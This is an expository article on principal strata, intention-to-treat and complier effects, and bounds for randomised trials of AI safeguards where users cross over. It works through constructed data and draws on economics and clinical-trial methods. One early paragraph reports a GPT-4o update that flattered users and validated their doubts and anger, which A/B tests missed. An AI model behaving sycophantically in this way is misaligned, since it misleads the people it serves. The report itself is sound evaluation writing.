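# Principal strata and bounds for randomised trials of AI safeguards with crossover

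## A randomised trial of an AI safeguard, and how crossover distorts it

In a randomised trial of an AI safeguard, a developer randomly chooses which deployments of its system receive a new safety measure, such as a stricter harm filter, and then compares how often things go wrong with and without it. A deployment is the unit the developer randomises, either one user's account or one organisation's installation of the system. Deployments chosen to receive the safeguard form the assigned arm of the trial, and the rest form the control arm. The comparison is simple if every deployment follows its assignment. In practice, some users in the control arm obtain the safeguard anyway, and some in the assigned arm switch it off. This is called crossover, and it means the same trial could estimate several different effects.

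Researchers in medicine, economics and education have worked on the problem for decades. One of their methods, principal stratification, sorts units by what they would do under each assignment. When the data do not determine a single value for an effect, the method can still give bounds, which are the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. No published trial of an AI safeguard appears to have used such bounds, so the example below is a hypothetical safeguard trial modelled on a study of American school lotteries.

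### Why leave it to chance

A developer can learn a lot about a safeguard without live users. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports a typical offline result, in which a supervisory system named SHIELD cut the number of test conversations with concerning content from 64 of 498 (12.9%) to 26 (5.2%). It also wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 conversations that were fine. But how much harm the filter prevents in use depends partly on whether people keep it running, and an offline test can't show whether they would turn it off or switch to another account because false alarms annoyed them.

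This is the reason for running a live trial, which software companies call an A/B test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small A/B tests as one of the last checks before a model update goes out, after offline evaluations and safety testing. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o did well in these tests but turned out to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and the company began to withdraw it within days. The tests had recorded thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, and usage patterns, none of which picked up sycophancy well. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, but a trial can still miss a harm if its outcomes are badly chosen.

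The language of potential outcomes shows most clearly why randomisation makes the trial arms comparable. Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young (2025), in *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance*, trace this language to Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin's extension of it in 1974. For a single deployment, such as a bank's customer-service assistant, Y(1) is the outcome during the trial if the developer assigns it the safeguard, and Y(0) is the outcome if the developer assigns it to the control arm. Each equals 1 if there is a serious incident and 0 if there is none. The deployment has both potential outcomes, whether or not anyone observes them. The effect of assignment on this deployment is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if assignment to the safeguard averts an incident, 0 if it makes no difference, and +1 if it causes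 one.

Nobody can observe both outcomes, with and without assignment to the safeguard, for the same deployment, so researchers have to compare different deployments, as Imbens and Angrist (1994) point out. The comparison is fair if assignment is random. The average outcome in the control arm then shows, within sampling error, what the average in the assigned arm would have been without the assignment.

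Random assignment does not control what people do afterwards. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, contrasts two traditions. Statisticians began with agricultural experiments, in which the units were plots of land that could not choose their fertiliser. Economists began with people who choose their own treatment, so those who choose different treatments already differ before any treatment takes effect. Imbens uses an old example of workers who choose between hunting and fishing according to which they do better. The average catch of those who chose to fish is a poor guide to what the hunters would catch if they fished. A safeguard trial starts out like the fertiliser experiment, but crossover makes it more like the hunting and fishing example, because some participants then choose their own treatment.

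### How crossover arises

Controls can obtain the safeguard itself, a form of crossover known as leakage. For example, an administrator might find the setting and enable it, or ask the developer's support staff to do so. Controls can also install an equivalent. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models that classify text under whatever policy the user supplies. Because the model weights are open, an organisation can run such a filter in front of its own system without asking anyone. It would not have the new safeguard, but it would no longer be an unprotected control.

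In the assigned arm, users cross over in the opposite direction, by avoiding the filter. Some opt out because it blocks requests they consider harmless. Others leave it on and move the requests it would block to an account that lacks it. This is harder to deal with, because the developer's logs still record a protected deployment while the risky use happens elsewhere. Unless the developer can link the two accounts, it will not know that crossover has taken place.

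These problems also arise in other AI trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of how AI access changes what people can do, lists unsanctioned AI use by the control group and uneven compliance with instructions among the main threats to such trials.

### A constructed example

Suppose a developer randomises 10,000 deployments and records whether each one has at least one serious incident during the trial. Each deployment ends up running the new safeguard, a filter of its own, or nothing extra. The figures are invented and, to keep the arithmetic simple, assumed to have no sampling error. They are weighted so that each arm represents all 10,000 deployments, because some had a better chance of assignment than others.

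| Condition (constructed data) | Assigned arm: share | Assigned arm: incident rate | Control arm: share | Control arm: incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New safeguard | 80% | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| Own filter | 5% | 6% | 25% | 4% |
| Nothing extra | 15% | 8% | 65% | 11% |

The three conditions are modelled on the school study. *Bounding, an accessible method for estimating principal causal effects, examined and explained* (Miratrix, Furey and colleagues, 2017) analysed lotteries for places at early college high schools in North Carolina, small schools where pupils start college courses in ninth grade. A pupil could attend one of these, a high-quality ordinary school or a low-quality one. About 86% of the pupils who won an offer attended an early college school, as did about 3% of those who did not, so there was less crossover than in the constructed trial.

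In the table, deployments that run the new safeguard have an incident rate of 5% in the assigned arm and 9% in the control arm, though the software is the same. Deployments with nothing extra have a rate of 8% in the assigned arm and 11% in the control arm. If assignment has no effect beyond changing what people run, these gaps can only come from differences between the deployments in each group. For example, the controls who sought out the safeguard may have done so because their users kept asking for dangerous things, which would give them more incidents than most even with the filter on.

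### What each deployment would have done

The way out is to classify deployments by what they would run under both assignments instead of by what they did run under one. There are four possibilities:

- A complier runs the new safeguard if assigned it and not otherwise.
- An always-taker runs it under either assignment.
- A never-taker runs it under neither.
- A defier runs it only if not assigned it.

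These are examples of principal strata, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin defined in 2002. As Papazoglou and colleagues set out the definition, a principal stratum contains all the units that share the same pair of potential responses to assignment, one if assigned the treatment and one if not. A comparison of potential outcomes within a stratum is a principal effect. Frangakis and Rubin proved that any such effect is a causal effect, because it compares the same set of units under two assignments. A comparison of the deployments that ran the safeguard in each arm lacks this property, because the two arms' groups contain different kinds of deployment. A deployment's stratum is the same whichever arm it is assigned to, so an analyst can treat it like a characteristic that existed before the trial but was not recorded.

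Three conditions give finer strata. Miratrix and colleagues define them by the pair of school types a pupil would attend with and without an offer, which gives nine possible pairs. In the safeguard trial, a deployment is an always-taker under one of these pairs, a complier under two, a defier under two and a never-taker under four. The two kinds of complier differ in whether they would otherwise run their own filter or nothing extra. This difference matters in practice because replacing a working filter with a better one is a smaller change than going from no filter to one.

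A deployment's type depends on the trial as much as on the deployment itself. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for field experimenters, notes that changing how people are encouraged to take a treatment can change the share of compliers. A trial of a safeguard that takes three menus to disable will have more compliers than a trial of one with a visible off switch.

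Unfortunately the trial shows only half of each pair. An assigned deployment that runs the safeguard could be a complier, or it could be an always-taker that would have run it anyway. Sorting the other groups in the same way gives this picture, again for the constructed example:

| | Runs the new safeguard | Does not run it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned arm | Compliers and always-takers (80%) | Never-takers and defiers (20%) |
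| Control arm | Always-takers and defiers (10%) | Compliers and never-takers (90%) |

Every cell mixes two types, so the developer cannot be certain of any single deployment's type. Papazoglou and colleagues warn against confusing compliers with "observed compliers", the units that happened to do what their arm prescribed. A never-taker in the control arm, for example, is an observed complier but not a complier. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) points out that the share of compliers can be known while their average outcomes remain hidden in the mixtures, so knowing the share does not help much.

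### Three assumptions in plain words

Analysts usually make headway by adding assumptions, and three recur in almost every method for trials with crossover.

Monotonicity is the assumption that there are no defiers, operators who would run the safeguard if assigned to control but not if assigned to use it. Under this assumption, the 20% of the assigned arm without the safeguard must be never-takers, and the 10% of controls with it must be always-takers. Because assignment was random, both arms have the same shares of each type, which leaves 70% for the compliers. The assigned operators who run the safeguard are still a mix of compliers and always-takers, and the controls who don't are a mix of compliers and never-takers.

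The exclusion restriction assumes that assignment does not affect a deployment's outcome if it leaves the deployment's condition unchanged. EGAP describes this as outcomes responding to treatments, not to assignments. A never-taker that runs nothing extra in either arm must have the same chance of an incident in both, so an email announcing the safeguard must not make its staff more careful. If the email prompts staff to install their own filter, assignment has changed the deployment's condition and the restriction no longer covers it.

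No interference means that one deployment's outcome does not depend on another's assignment. Imbens admits that the hunters would violate this assumption, since one hunter's success leaves fewer animals for the rest. A safeguard could also violate it through spillover, for instance if blocked attackers moved on to unprotected accounts. The notation above implicitly relied on this assumption, because without it a deployment would have a separate potential outcome for every way of dividing the 10,000 between the arms, and Y(1) and Y(0) would not be single numbers.

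### Two natural comparisons that mislead

An analyst who had never heard of strata would probably try one of two things. A per-protocol analysis keeps only the deployments that did what their arm prescribed. In the constructed trial this means comparing assigned users of the safeguard, with an incident rate of 5%, with the controls that did not run it. The rate for those controls averages over the ones with their own filter and the ones with nothing extra:

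(25 × 4% + 65 × 11%) / 90 = 9.06%

The difference is −4.06 percentage points.

An as-treated analysis ignores the arms and compares everyone who ran the safeguard with everyone who did not. With the arms weighted equally, the two rates are:

- users: (80 × 5% + 10 × 9%) / 90 = 5.44%
- non-users: (5 × 6% + 15 × 8% + 25 × 4% + 65 × 11%) / 110 = 8.77%

This time the difference is −3.33 points.

The two answers disagree, and neither is a good estimate of what the safeguard does. The shares of each type, which we can calculate by assuming monotonicity, show why. With 100 deployments in each arm, the per-protocol analysis compares 70 compliers and 10 always-takers with 70 compliers and 20 never-takers. The as-treated analysis is more imbalanced because it puts the always-takers from both arms (20) on one side and the never-takers from both arms (40) on the other. Both methods compare groups that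 people partly selected themselves into, so random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable.

In this example, selection makes the safeguard look weaker than it is for compliers. Always-takers have a 9% incident rate even with the safeguard running, which raises the average among users. Never-takers have a 7.5% rate without it, averaged over the 5% of the assigned arm who have their own filter and the 15% who have nothing extra. If never-takers behave the same way in the control arm, they lower the average among non-users there, so both groups narrow the gap between users and non-users.

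The error can also run the other way, so a developer cannot assume that the naive figure is a cautious one. Lee, Feller and Rabe-Hesketh (2023), in *Instrumental Variables Analysis of Randomized Experiments with One-Sided Noncompliance*, reanalyse a trial in Indonesia that offered vitamin A supplements to infants in randomly chosen villages. No control infant received the supplements, so crossover went only one way. Death rates can be calculated from their table, which covers 23,682 infants. Among infants in the assigned villages who did not get the supplements, 34 of 2,419 died, or about 14 per 1,000, compared with about 6 per 1,000 in the control villages. Since neither group got the supplements, the infants whom the programme failed to reach were evidently at much higher risk to begin with, and leaving them out of the assigned arm makes the treatment look more effective than it was. A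 per-protocol comparison on these data gives about 5.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 and an as-treated comparison about 6.5, while Lee and colleagues estimate the effect among compliers at about 3.2.

In simulations by Papazoglou and colleagues, the per-protocol method recovered the complier effect when non-compliance was random. But non-compliance is unlikely to be random when people switch off a harm filter because it blocks what they want to do.

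### Which effect?

The right effect to compute instead depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A developer that plans to offer the safeguard as a default, with an off switch, may want the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of assignment and counts the opt-outs as part of the result. A developer that wants to know what the filter does among those for whom assignment changes whether they run it would use the complier effect. Miratrix and colleagues split the compliers further by what they would otherwise have had, because a school authority choosing where to open new schools needs to know whether pupils there already have good ones. A developer faces the same question when some of its customers run their own filters, and bounds are used to address it.

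Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, object to this whole approach. They argue that effects within principal strata have no direct relevance for people who must decide about a treatment, because nobody can identify a stratum's members. Besides the effect of assignment, they favour the per-protocol effect, by which they mean the effect if everybody had adhered, not the effect among those who did, which is how the naive analysis above tends to be read. The effect under full adherence seems more useful to a developer about to make the filter compulsory. Estimating it, though, requires measuring and adjusting for the reasons people crossed over. In the constructed trial, the estimate would also have to cover the 20% of deployments that would not run the new safeguard under either assignment,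 so their outcomes with it have never been observed.

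## The effect of assignment and the effect among compliers

The intention-to-treat (ITT) effect is the easiest of these quantities to compute, as it is just the difference between the two arms' overall incident rates. In the constructed trial:

- assigned arm: 0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 6% + 0.15 × 8% = 5.50%
- control arm: 0.10 × 9% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.65 × 11% = 9.05%

Assignment lowers the incident rate by 3.55 percentage points. The developer would expect 550 of the 10,000 deployments to have a serious incident if it assigned the safeguard to all of them, and 905 if it assigned the safeguard to none but left it as easy to obtain as in the trial.

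### The case for the effect of assignment

The main advantage of the ITT effect is that it needs few assumptions. It compares all the deployments in one randomised arm with all those in the other, so nothing operators do after randomisation can unbalance the comparison. The analyst doesn't have to rule out defiers, or assume that an email announcing the safeguard leaves the staff's behaviour unchanged. If the email makes them more careful, their extra care is part of the effect of assignment, and customers will probably get the same email when the safeguard goes out to everyone. The analyst still has to assume no interference and have an outcome for every deployment.

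Poor records of uptake do not bias the ITT effect either. If some users move their risky requests to a second account, an analysis that sorts deployments by what they ran will start from the wrong stratum shares. Estimating the ITT effect does not require those shares. The developer only has to trace the second account's incidents back to the user it randomised, though that is hard.

The ITT effect also suits the decision that developers usually face. A developer rarely controls what its customers run, but it chooses what to offer, what to switch on by default and how prominent to make the off switch. The ITT effect measures the result of offering a safeguard, with the opt-outs included. If a filter works well but annoys half its users into disabling it, the ITT effect will correctly be smaller than the offline tests suggested.

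Guideline 13 of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also makes the ITT analysis primary and treats the complier effect as a "sensitivity check". It also calls for researchers to track actual use through activity logs, screen recordings or similar means. The glossary's reason for using ITT is that it suits decisions about deploying AI at scale, where uptake will vary. The guidelines are a new proposal and have not been piloted. They concern trials of AI access, so applying them to safeguards is an extension.

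Medicine has a more developed standard. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common rules, introduced the ITT principle in a guideline called E9. It later qualified the principle in an addendum, published in the US as FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). The addendum centres on intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. A patient might stop taking the drug or switch to another, for example. Crossover is also an intercurrent event. Under the addendum, researchers should decide how their question will account for each such event before they design the trial, and it describes five strategies for doing so. The right-hand column below applies these strategies to an assigned deployment that switches the filter off.

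| Strategy | Treatment of an intercurrent event | In a safeguard trial |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the outcome regardless of the event | Count incidents before and after the switch-off |
| Hypothetical | Ask what would have happened without the event | Estimate the incidents if there had been no off switch |
| Composite variable | Make the event part of the outcome | Count switching off as a failure in itself |
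| While on treatment | Use outcomes up to the event | Count incidents only until the switch-off |
| Principal stratum | Study only units that would, or would not, have the event | Estimate the effect among compliers |

A developer that applies the treatment policy strategy to every kind of crossover estimates the ITT effect. The treatment under study is then "the safeguard, with the freedom to disable it". The FDA text considers this strategy more generally acceptable to regulators when another estimand would be of greater clinical interest but there is no agreed, reliable way to estimate it. It recommends also reporting the other estimand and discussing its limitations. It says that principal stratum analyses usually require strong assumptions. The clinical standard therefore treats the ITT effect as one of five legitimate targets, preferable to the others mainly because it can be estimated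 more reliably.

The choice of strategy also determines what the developer has to record. A treatment policy analysis needs outcomes from after the event. If the developer stops logging incidents once an operator disables the filter, it must assume that deployments where the filter was disabled resemble those where it stayed on, an assumption the FDA text calls often implausible. It would be especially doubtful here, since many operators disable a filter because it keeps blocking them.

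### What leakage does to it

Each control that obtains the safeguard makes the two arms more alike, so the ITT effect shrinks towards zero even though the safeguard works as well as before. In a trial meant to show that a new safeguard is worth having, this only makes the case harder to prove. It becomes dangerous when a finding of "no difference" would lead the developer to act, for example by removing a safeguard that is expensive to run.

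Suppose the developer will withdraw the filter unless assignment prevents at least 2.5 incidents per 100 deployments. In the constructed trial, where 10% of controls obtain the filter, assignment prevents 3.55 and the developer keeps it. If 40% of controls obtained the filter and its effect among compliers were the same, assignment would prevent only 2.03 and the developer would withdraw it.

Clinical statisticians know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an established one. The FDA text warns that after patients stop or switch treatment, responses in the two groups can look more similar for reasons unrelated to how similar the treatments are. It suggests that such trials could use estimands that directly address the events that reduce the difference between groups.

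Ten per cent of the controls ran the safeguard because they could get at it. If the developer deletes the safeguard, these always-takers lose it too, and the trial has no data on how they would fare without it. The 355 incidents are the effect of assigning the filter compared with leaving it for people to find, so deleting it could lead to more than 355 extra incidents. Opt-out rates may also change after rollout, once instructions for disabling the filter spread or a redesign buries the setting. A trial that works hard to keep people on their assigned condition makes the mismatch with practice worse because, as the FDA text points out, measures to reduce events that would normally occur in practice can make a trial's results less applicable outside it.

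Defenders of ITT have a good answer on dilution. They can say that −2.03 is a correct estimate of what the offer adds when 40% of customers get the filter anyway, and that the mistake is to read it as the effect of having the filter. The developer can guard against that mistake by publishing uptake in each arm beside the effect. It can also set its threshold for withdrawal in terms of the quantity the trial estimates, and look at the whole confidence interval, since a result statistically indistinguishable from zero may be equally compatible with a large benefit.

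The ITT effect is less informative about changes after rollout. Published uptake figures can show that conditions have changed, but not what the effect is under the new conditions. To work that out, the developer needs to know how much difference the safeguard makes in each deployment that starts running it. The ITT effect on its own is therefore a poor guide to whether to remove a safeguard.

### Deriving the effect among compliers

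The complier effect comes from the same ITT figure with two more assumptions. The ITT effect is an average over the four types of deployment. If p stands for a type's share of all deployments and E for the average effect of assignment on that type, then

ITT = p(complier) × E(complier) + p(always-taker) × E(always-taker) + p(never-taker) × E(never-taker) + p(defier) × E(defier)

This is only arithmetic, and holds in any trial. Randomisation allows the analyst to estimate the left-hand side. The rest takes four steps.

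1. By the exclusion restriction, assignment has no effect on always-takers or never-takers, so E(always-taker) and E(never-taker) are both zero. Because the constructed trial has three conditions, this step also requires each never-taker to stick with the same alternative, its own filter or nothing extra, in both arms.
2. By monotonicity there are no defiers, so p(defier) is zero. The equation shrinks to ITT = p(complier) × E(complier).
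3. The share of compliers is the 70% found earlier, which equals the difference in uptake between the arms, 0.80 − 0.10.
4. Dividing the ITT effect by that share gives E(complier) = −3.55 / 0.70 = −5.07 percentage points.

All 355 averted incidents were among the 7,000 compliers, or about one for every 20 deployments that used the filter because they were assigned to it.

The same reasoning gives the two incident rates whose difference is the effect among compliers. Assigned deployments running the safeguard contribute 80% × 5% = 4.0 points to their arm's incident rate, of which always-takers account for 10% × 9% = 0.9. Dividing the remaining 3.1 points by the compliers' 70% share gives a rate of 4.43% with the safeguard. Controls without the safeguard contribute 8.15 points, of which never-takers account for 20% × 7.5% = 1.5. The remaining 6.65 points give compliers a rate of 9.50% without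 the safeguard. The safeguard therefore cuts the compliers' incident rate by slightly more than half, which neither naive comparison (−4.06 or −3.33 points) would have shown.

Imbens and Angrist (1994) gave the general proof in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. Earlier results required some group whose chance of treatment was zero, which in a trial means controls who cannot get the treatment. Imbens and Angrist replaced that requirement with monotonicity, so their method works even when some controls get the treatment. They note that randomising the assignment does not by itself guarantee the exclusion restriction. They also describe monotonicity as fundamentally untestable, though they found it plausible for a medical trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to comply.

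In *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996) connected the ratio to Rubin's potential outcomes. They also explained that if the assumptions fail, the ratio is still the ITT effect on the outcome divided by the ITT effect on uptake, but it can't be interpreted as anybody's average effect. De Chaisemartin (2017) notes, for example, that if there are defiers, the ratio estimates a weighted difference between the effect on compliers and the effect on defiers.

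The derivation shows that the AI evaluation guidelines are imprecise in two places. Their glossary describes compliers as the participants who actually used the AI system, which is accurate only when controls have no access to it. In the constructed trial, one in eight of the assigned deployments that ran the safeguard is an always-taker. The phrase "sensitivity check" is also imprecise. In the FDA text, a sensitivity analysis keeps the estimand fixed and varies the assumptions behind the estimate, but the complier effect is a different estimand. The gap between −3.55 and −5.07 therefore results from the complier share of 0.70 and doesn't indicate that either figure is fragile. An appendix to the guidelines gives better advice, calling the two estimands distinct and recommending that researchers report them separately. The complier effect then needs its own sensitivity analyses.

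Computing the ratio also requires deciding what counts as running the safeguard. In Guideline 13's example, a participant complies by using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Under that cut-off, a deployment that would filter 70% of its requests if assigned the safeguard and none otherwise is a never-taker, although assignment probably lowers its risk. The ratio then overstates the filter's effect because it attributes the incidents averted in that deployment to the compliers.

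The complier effect is useful for weighing the filter's benefit against its drawbacks. A filter slows responses and refuses some harmless requests wherever it runs. Assignment adds these drawbacks only in deployments whose condition it changes, and the same deployments get the benefit. The filter is worthwhile among compliers if avoiding 5.07 incidents per 100 deployments justifies the drawbacks in each deployment. Comparing those drawbacks with 3.55 would average the benefit over 100 deployments and count the drawbacks in all of them, although assignment caused only 70 to start running the filter.

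### The cost in sample size

Dividing by the complier share does not recover the information that crossover destroys. In the simplest case, where the variance of the error term (σ²) is the same in both arms, the formula given by Imbens and Angrist puts the variance of the estimate at

σ² × Var(Z) / (N × Cov(D, Z)²)

where N is the number of deployments, Z is 1 for an assigned deployment and 0 for a control, and D is 1 for a deployment that runs the safeguard and 0 for one that does not. If the chance of assignment is q and the complier share is p, Var(Z) equals q(1 − q) and Cov(D, Z) equals q(1 − q)p. The variance is then σ² / (N × q(1 − q) × p²). To keep it constant as p falls, N has to grow in proportion to 1/p².

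When the complier share is one half, the ITT effect is half as large as the complier effect, so a trial needs four times the sample to detect it. The table applies this rule to the constructed example, with 20% of the assigned arm opting out and a complier effect of −5.07 points throughout.

| Leakage (constructed data) | Complier share | ITT effect, in points | Sample needed, relative to full compliance |
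|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | −3.55 | 2.0 times |
| 20% | 0.60 | −3.04 | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 0.40 | −2.03 | 6.25 times |
| 60% | 0.20 | −1.01 | 25 times |
| 70% | 0.10 | −0.51 | 100 times |

Holding the complier effect fixed is a simplification. As leakage rises, some compliers become always-takers, and the remaining compliers may benefit more or less from the filter than those who switched. But the table still gives a fair idea of the scale. A developer that would need 5,000 deployments under full compliance needs about 10,200 with 10% leakage and 31,250 with 40%. Opt-outs increase the required number of deployments as much as leakage does, because a percentage point of either lowers the complier share by a point. Each point lost increases the number more when the complier share is already small.

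The AI evaluation guidelines increase the required sample size further by calling for a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, the stricter threshold alone multiplies the sample size by about 1.7. With 10% leakage and 20% opt-outs as well, the multiple is about 3.5. The guidelines' advice on sample size makes no allowance for crossover.

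A developer cannot make an inconclusive trial conclusive by reporting the complier effect. This effect is a ratio with the ITT effect as its numerator, so it is zero exactly when the ITT effect is zero. If the ITT estimate is not distinguishable from zero, the complier estimate generally won't be either, because although it is larger, its confidence interval is wider by about the same factor.

### When few deployments comply

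A small complier share reduces precision more than the sample-size rule suggests. Suppose the constructed trial had sampling error, with 5,000 deployments in each arm and each deployment equally likely to be assigned to either. The standard error of the ITT effect would be about half a percentage point. Dividing by the complier share of 0.70 gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for the effect among compliers, which is tolerable. With a complier share of 0.05, it would be about 10 points, more than the incident rate in the control arm.

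The denominator is itself an estimate, which adds a different sort of error. If the true difference in uptake is 70 points, an error of one point hardly matters. If the true difference is two points, the same error can double the ratio or cut it by a third, and an error of more than two points can reverse its sign. The usual formula for a confidence interval is reliable only when the denominator is well away from zero, so it can badly understate the ratio's variability when the difference in uptake is small.

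Dividing by the share of compliers also magnifies small violations of the assumptions. If the announcement email on its own lowers the incident rate by 0.2 points, the estimated complier effect is off by about 0.3 points when the share is 0.70, and by 4 points when it is 0.05. A larger sample does not reduce this error.

Economists call this the weak instrument problem. An instrument is a variable that shifts uptake and is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. Here, the instrument is the random assignment. *Cautions in IV*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the common rule of thumb that the first-stage F statistic should exceed 10. With one random assignment, F is the square of the ratio of the difference in uptake to its standard error. In the constructed trial, with 5,000 deployments in each arm, F would be about 9,800. In a pilot with 100 in each arm, where 80% of the assigned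 deployments and 60% of the controls run the safeguard, F would be exactly 10.

A large developer will therefore pass this test easily, but that should not reassure it much. With 5,000 deployments in each arm and a complier share of 0.20, the statistic is about 500, yet the standard error of the complier effect is still around 2.5 points, or half the effect. The test also does not show whether the email changed anybody's behaviour.

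### Is an effect on compliers worth knowing?

Even a precise estimate of the complier effect describes a set of deployments that nobody can list. Around 2010, several leading economists argued about whether this effect, which they called the local average treatment effect (LATE), is useful.

Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, argues that researchers should first decide what they want to know and then look for a method that estimates it, whereas with the ratio the choice of instrument determines which effect they estimate. He imagines the World Bank asking whether new railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities, and using the government's designation of some cities as a special infrastructure zone as its instrument. The ratio gives the average effect in cities that built a station because of the designation. This is typically not the average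 over the designated cities, or over all cities, and Deaton sees no general reason why the Bank should want it. He writes, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE". James Heckman and Sergio Urzúa had similarly complained in 2009 that the method hides problems of identification and interpretation behind an effect that seldom answers an interesting question.

Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, replied to that paper and to an earlier version of Deaton's. He concedes that the complier effect is often not the average that researchers set out to estimate, but he would rather have a credible answer for a well-defined subgroup than a doubtful one for the whole population. His example is a decision in California about whether to cut class sizes by 10%. The available evidence is a randomised experiment from Tennessee, a study of Israeli schools, and a study from Connecticut that uses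 natural variation in the number of children of each age. None of them estimates the effect of the cut in California, but Imbens thinks each should change what a policymaker there believes, and that the three together are considerably better than any one alone. The equivalent for a safeguard would be several trials, with different customers and different off switches.

Imbens also gives a reason to look past the ITT effect, which in a trial is the association between instrument and outcome. Economists who use instruments believe that the effect of the treatment itself is more likely to carry over to other settings. The safeguard example supports this to some extent, because the ITT effect changes whenever leakage changes, whereas the complier effect changes only if the new compliers respond differently from the old ones. This partly answers the objection that leakage after rollout may differ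 from leakage in the trial. A developer can multiply the complier effect by the change in uptake it expects, provided it has reason to think that the deployments whose uptake will change resemble those whose uptake changed in the trial.

Deaton clarified some passages in response but otherwise stood by his argument. He thinks the main thing to study is how effects vary from place to place, because this variation shows why a policy works where it does. An average over compliers hides it. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, proposes a compromise: make explicit the economic choices that are implicit in the LATE, so that it can be used to answer a wider range of policy questions. For a safeguard, this would mean modelling why operators keep or drop the filter, and using the model to predict what would happen in deployments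 where assignment did not change whether the filter was used.

The complaint that compliers are unidentifiable is only half right. The developer cannot name them, but it can estimate what they are like on average. It does so by computing the complier share separately within each slice, meaning a subgroup defined by characteristics recorded before assignment. Suppose, again as a constructed example, that 40% of the deployments are organisations' installations and 60% are individual accounts. Uptake among organisations is 90% in the assigned arm and 5% in the control arm, so 85% of them are compliers. For individual accounts the uptake figures are 73.3% and 13.3%, so 60% are compliers. Organisations then make up

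0.40 × 0.85 / 0.70 = 49%

of all compliers, compared with 40% of all deployments. The calculation needs randomisation and monotonicity but not the exclusion restriction, since it never uses the outcomes. A developer can repeat it for any characteristic it recorded beforehand, such as past incidents or volume of use, and see whether the compliers look like the customers it cares about. They could still differ in ways it did not record. According to Huber and Wüthrich (2019), in *Local Average and Quantile Treatment Effects under Endogeneity*, researchers have also proposed formal conditions and tests for whether the complier effect holds for the whole population, which seem important to them given this controversy.

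Deaton's criticism is weaker against a safeguard trial than against his railway example. In that example, the World Bank has no interest in infrastructure zones, which are only a convenient source of variation. A developer that randomises a default setting is testing the policy it may adopt, so the compliers are the deployments that the policy would affect, as long as the rollout resembles the trial. They are also a large group, making up 70% of deployments in the constructed example. If the developer plans to make the filter compulsory, the criticism regains its force, because the decision then covers always-takers and never-takers as well.

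His demand for the reasons behind an average also applies to the effect among compliers, because the figure of −5.07 points averages over compliers that would otherwise run their own filter and those that would otherwise run nothing extra.

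## Bounds for each kind of complier, as worked out for school lotteries

In the constructed trial, the complier effect of −5.07 points could combine a large benefit to deployments that would otherwise run nothing extra with no benefit to those with a good filter of their own. Miratrix and colleagues therefore look at each kind of complier separately. A trial usually cannot determine the separate effects exactly, and they prefer to report bounds rather than add enough assumptions to get a single value, because they consider those assumptions strong and often implausible.

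### The preschool question

The idea grew out of research on Head Start, an American programme that provides free preschool, mainly for poor families. In 2002 a randomised trial offered places to some of about 4,400 applicants. Many people concluded from its modest results that the programme did not work, although much of the control group also attended preschool. Of the control children with a recorded care setting, 13% attended Head Start anyway, 31% went to another preschool centre and 56% had home-based care.

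Feller, Grindal and colleagues (2016), in *Compared to What?*, therefore split the compliers by the care they would have had without Head Start. Enrolling raised vocabulary test scores by 0.18 standard deviations among all compliers, and by 0.23 among the about 70% who would otherwise have had home-based care. The estimated effect was zero among those who would otherwise have gone to another centre.

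These point estimates depend on an assumption about the shape of the data. The children who took up a Head Start place include some who would otherwise have gone to another centre, but the records don't show which ones. Feller and colleagues assumed that, after adjusting for the children's backgrounds, scores within each group follow a bell curve, so they could estimate the centre of each curve from the shape of the combined distribution. They acknowledge that most of the risk in their model comes from this assumption. It also limited them to outcomes with a suitable distribution, so they had to leave out a mathematics test and measures of behaviour. The method is even less useful for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a deployment had a serious incident, because the combined data give only an overall proportion of yeses, which could come from many different pairs of group proportions.

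Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, used a model of how families choose preschools and found a similar pattern in the same trial. They also argued that the overall complier effect is useful to a government thinking of expanding Head Start, because it measures what children gain relative to whatever they would otherwise have had. This holds as long as other preschools have room and the new entrants resemble the trial's compliers. The alternatives still affect the cost, since about a third of the compliers would have attended other preschools, many of them publicly funded, and moving them to Head Start saves money elsewhere. Kline and Walters calculated that Head Start roughly breaks even if these savings are ignored, and that its benefits are nearly twice its costs if they are counted.

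Their condition about new entrants is demanding, because the mix of compliers can change within a few years. Burde, Middleton and colleagues (2021), in *How to Account for Alternatives When Comparing Effects*, compare two trials of village classes in Afghanistan, from 2008 and 2015. The classes spared girls a long walk to a government school. Between the trials, the effect of offering a class on girls' test scores fell from 0.73 standard deviations to 0.35. The complier effect barely changed, from 1.06 to 1.04, although the 2015 figure has a standard error of 0.53.

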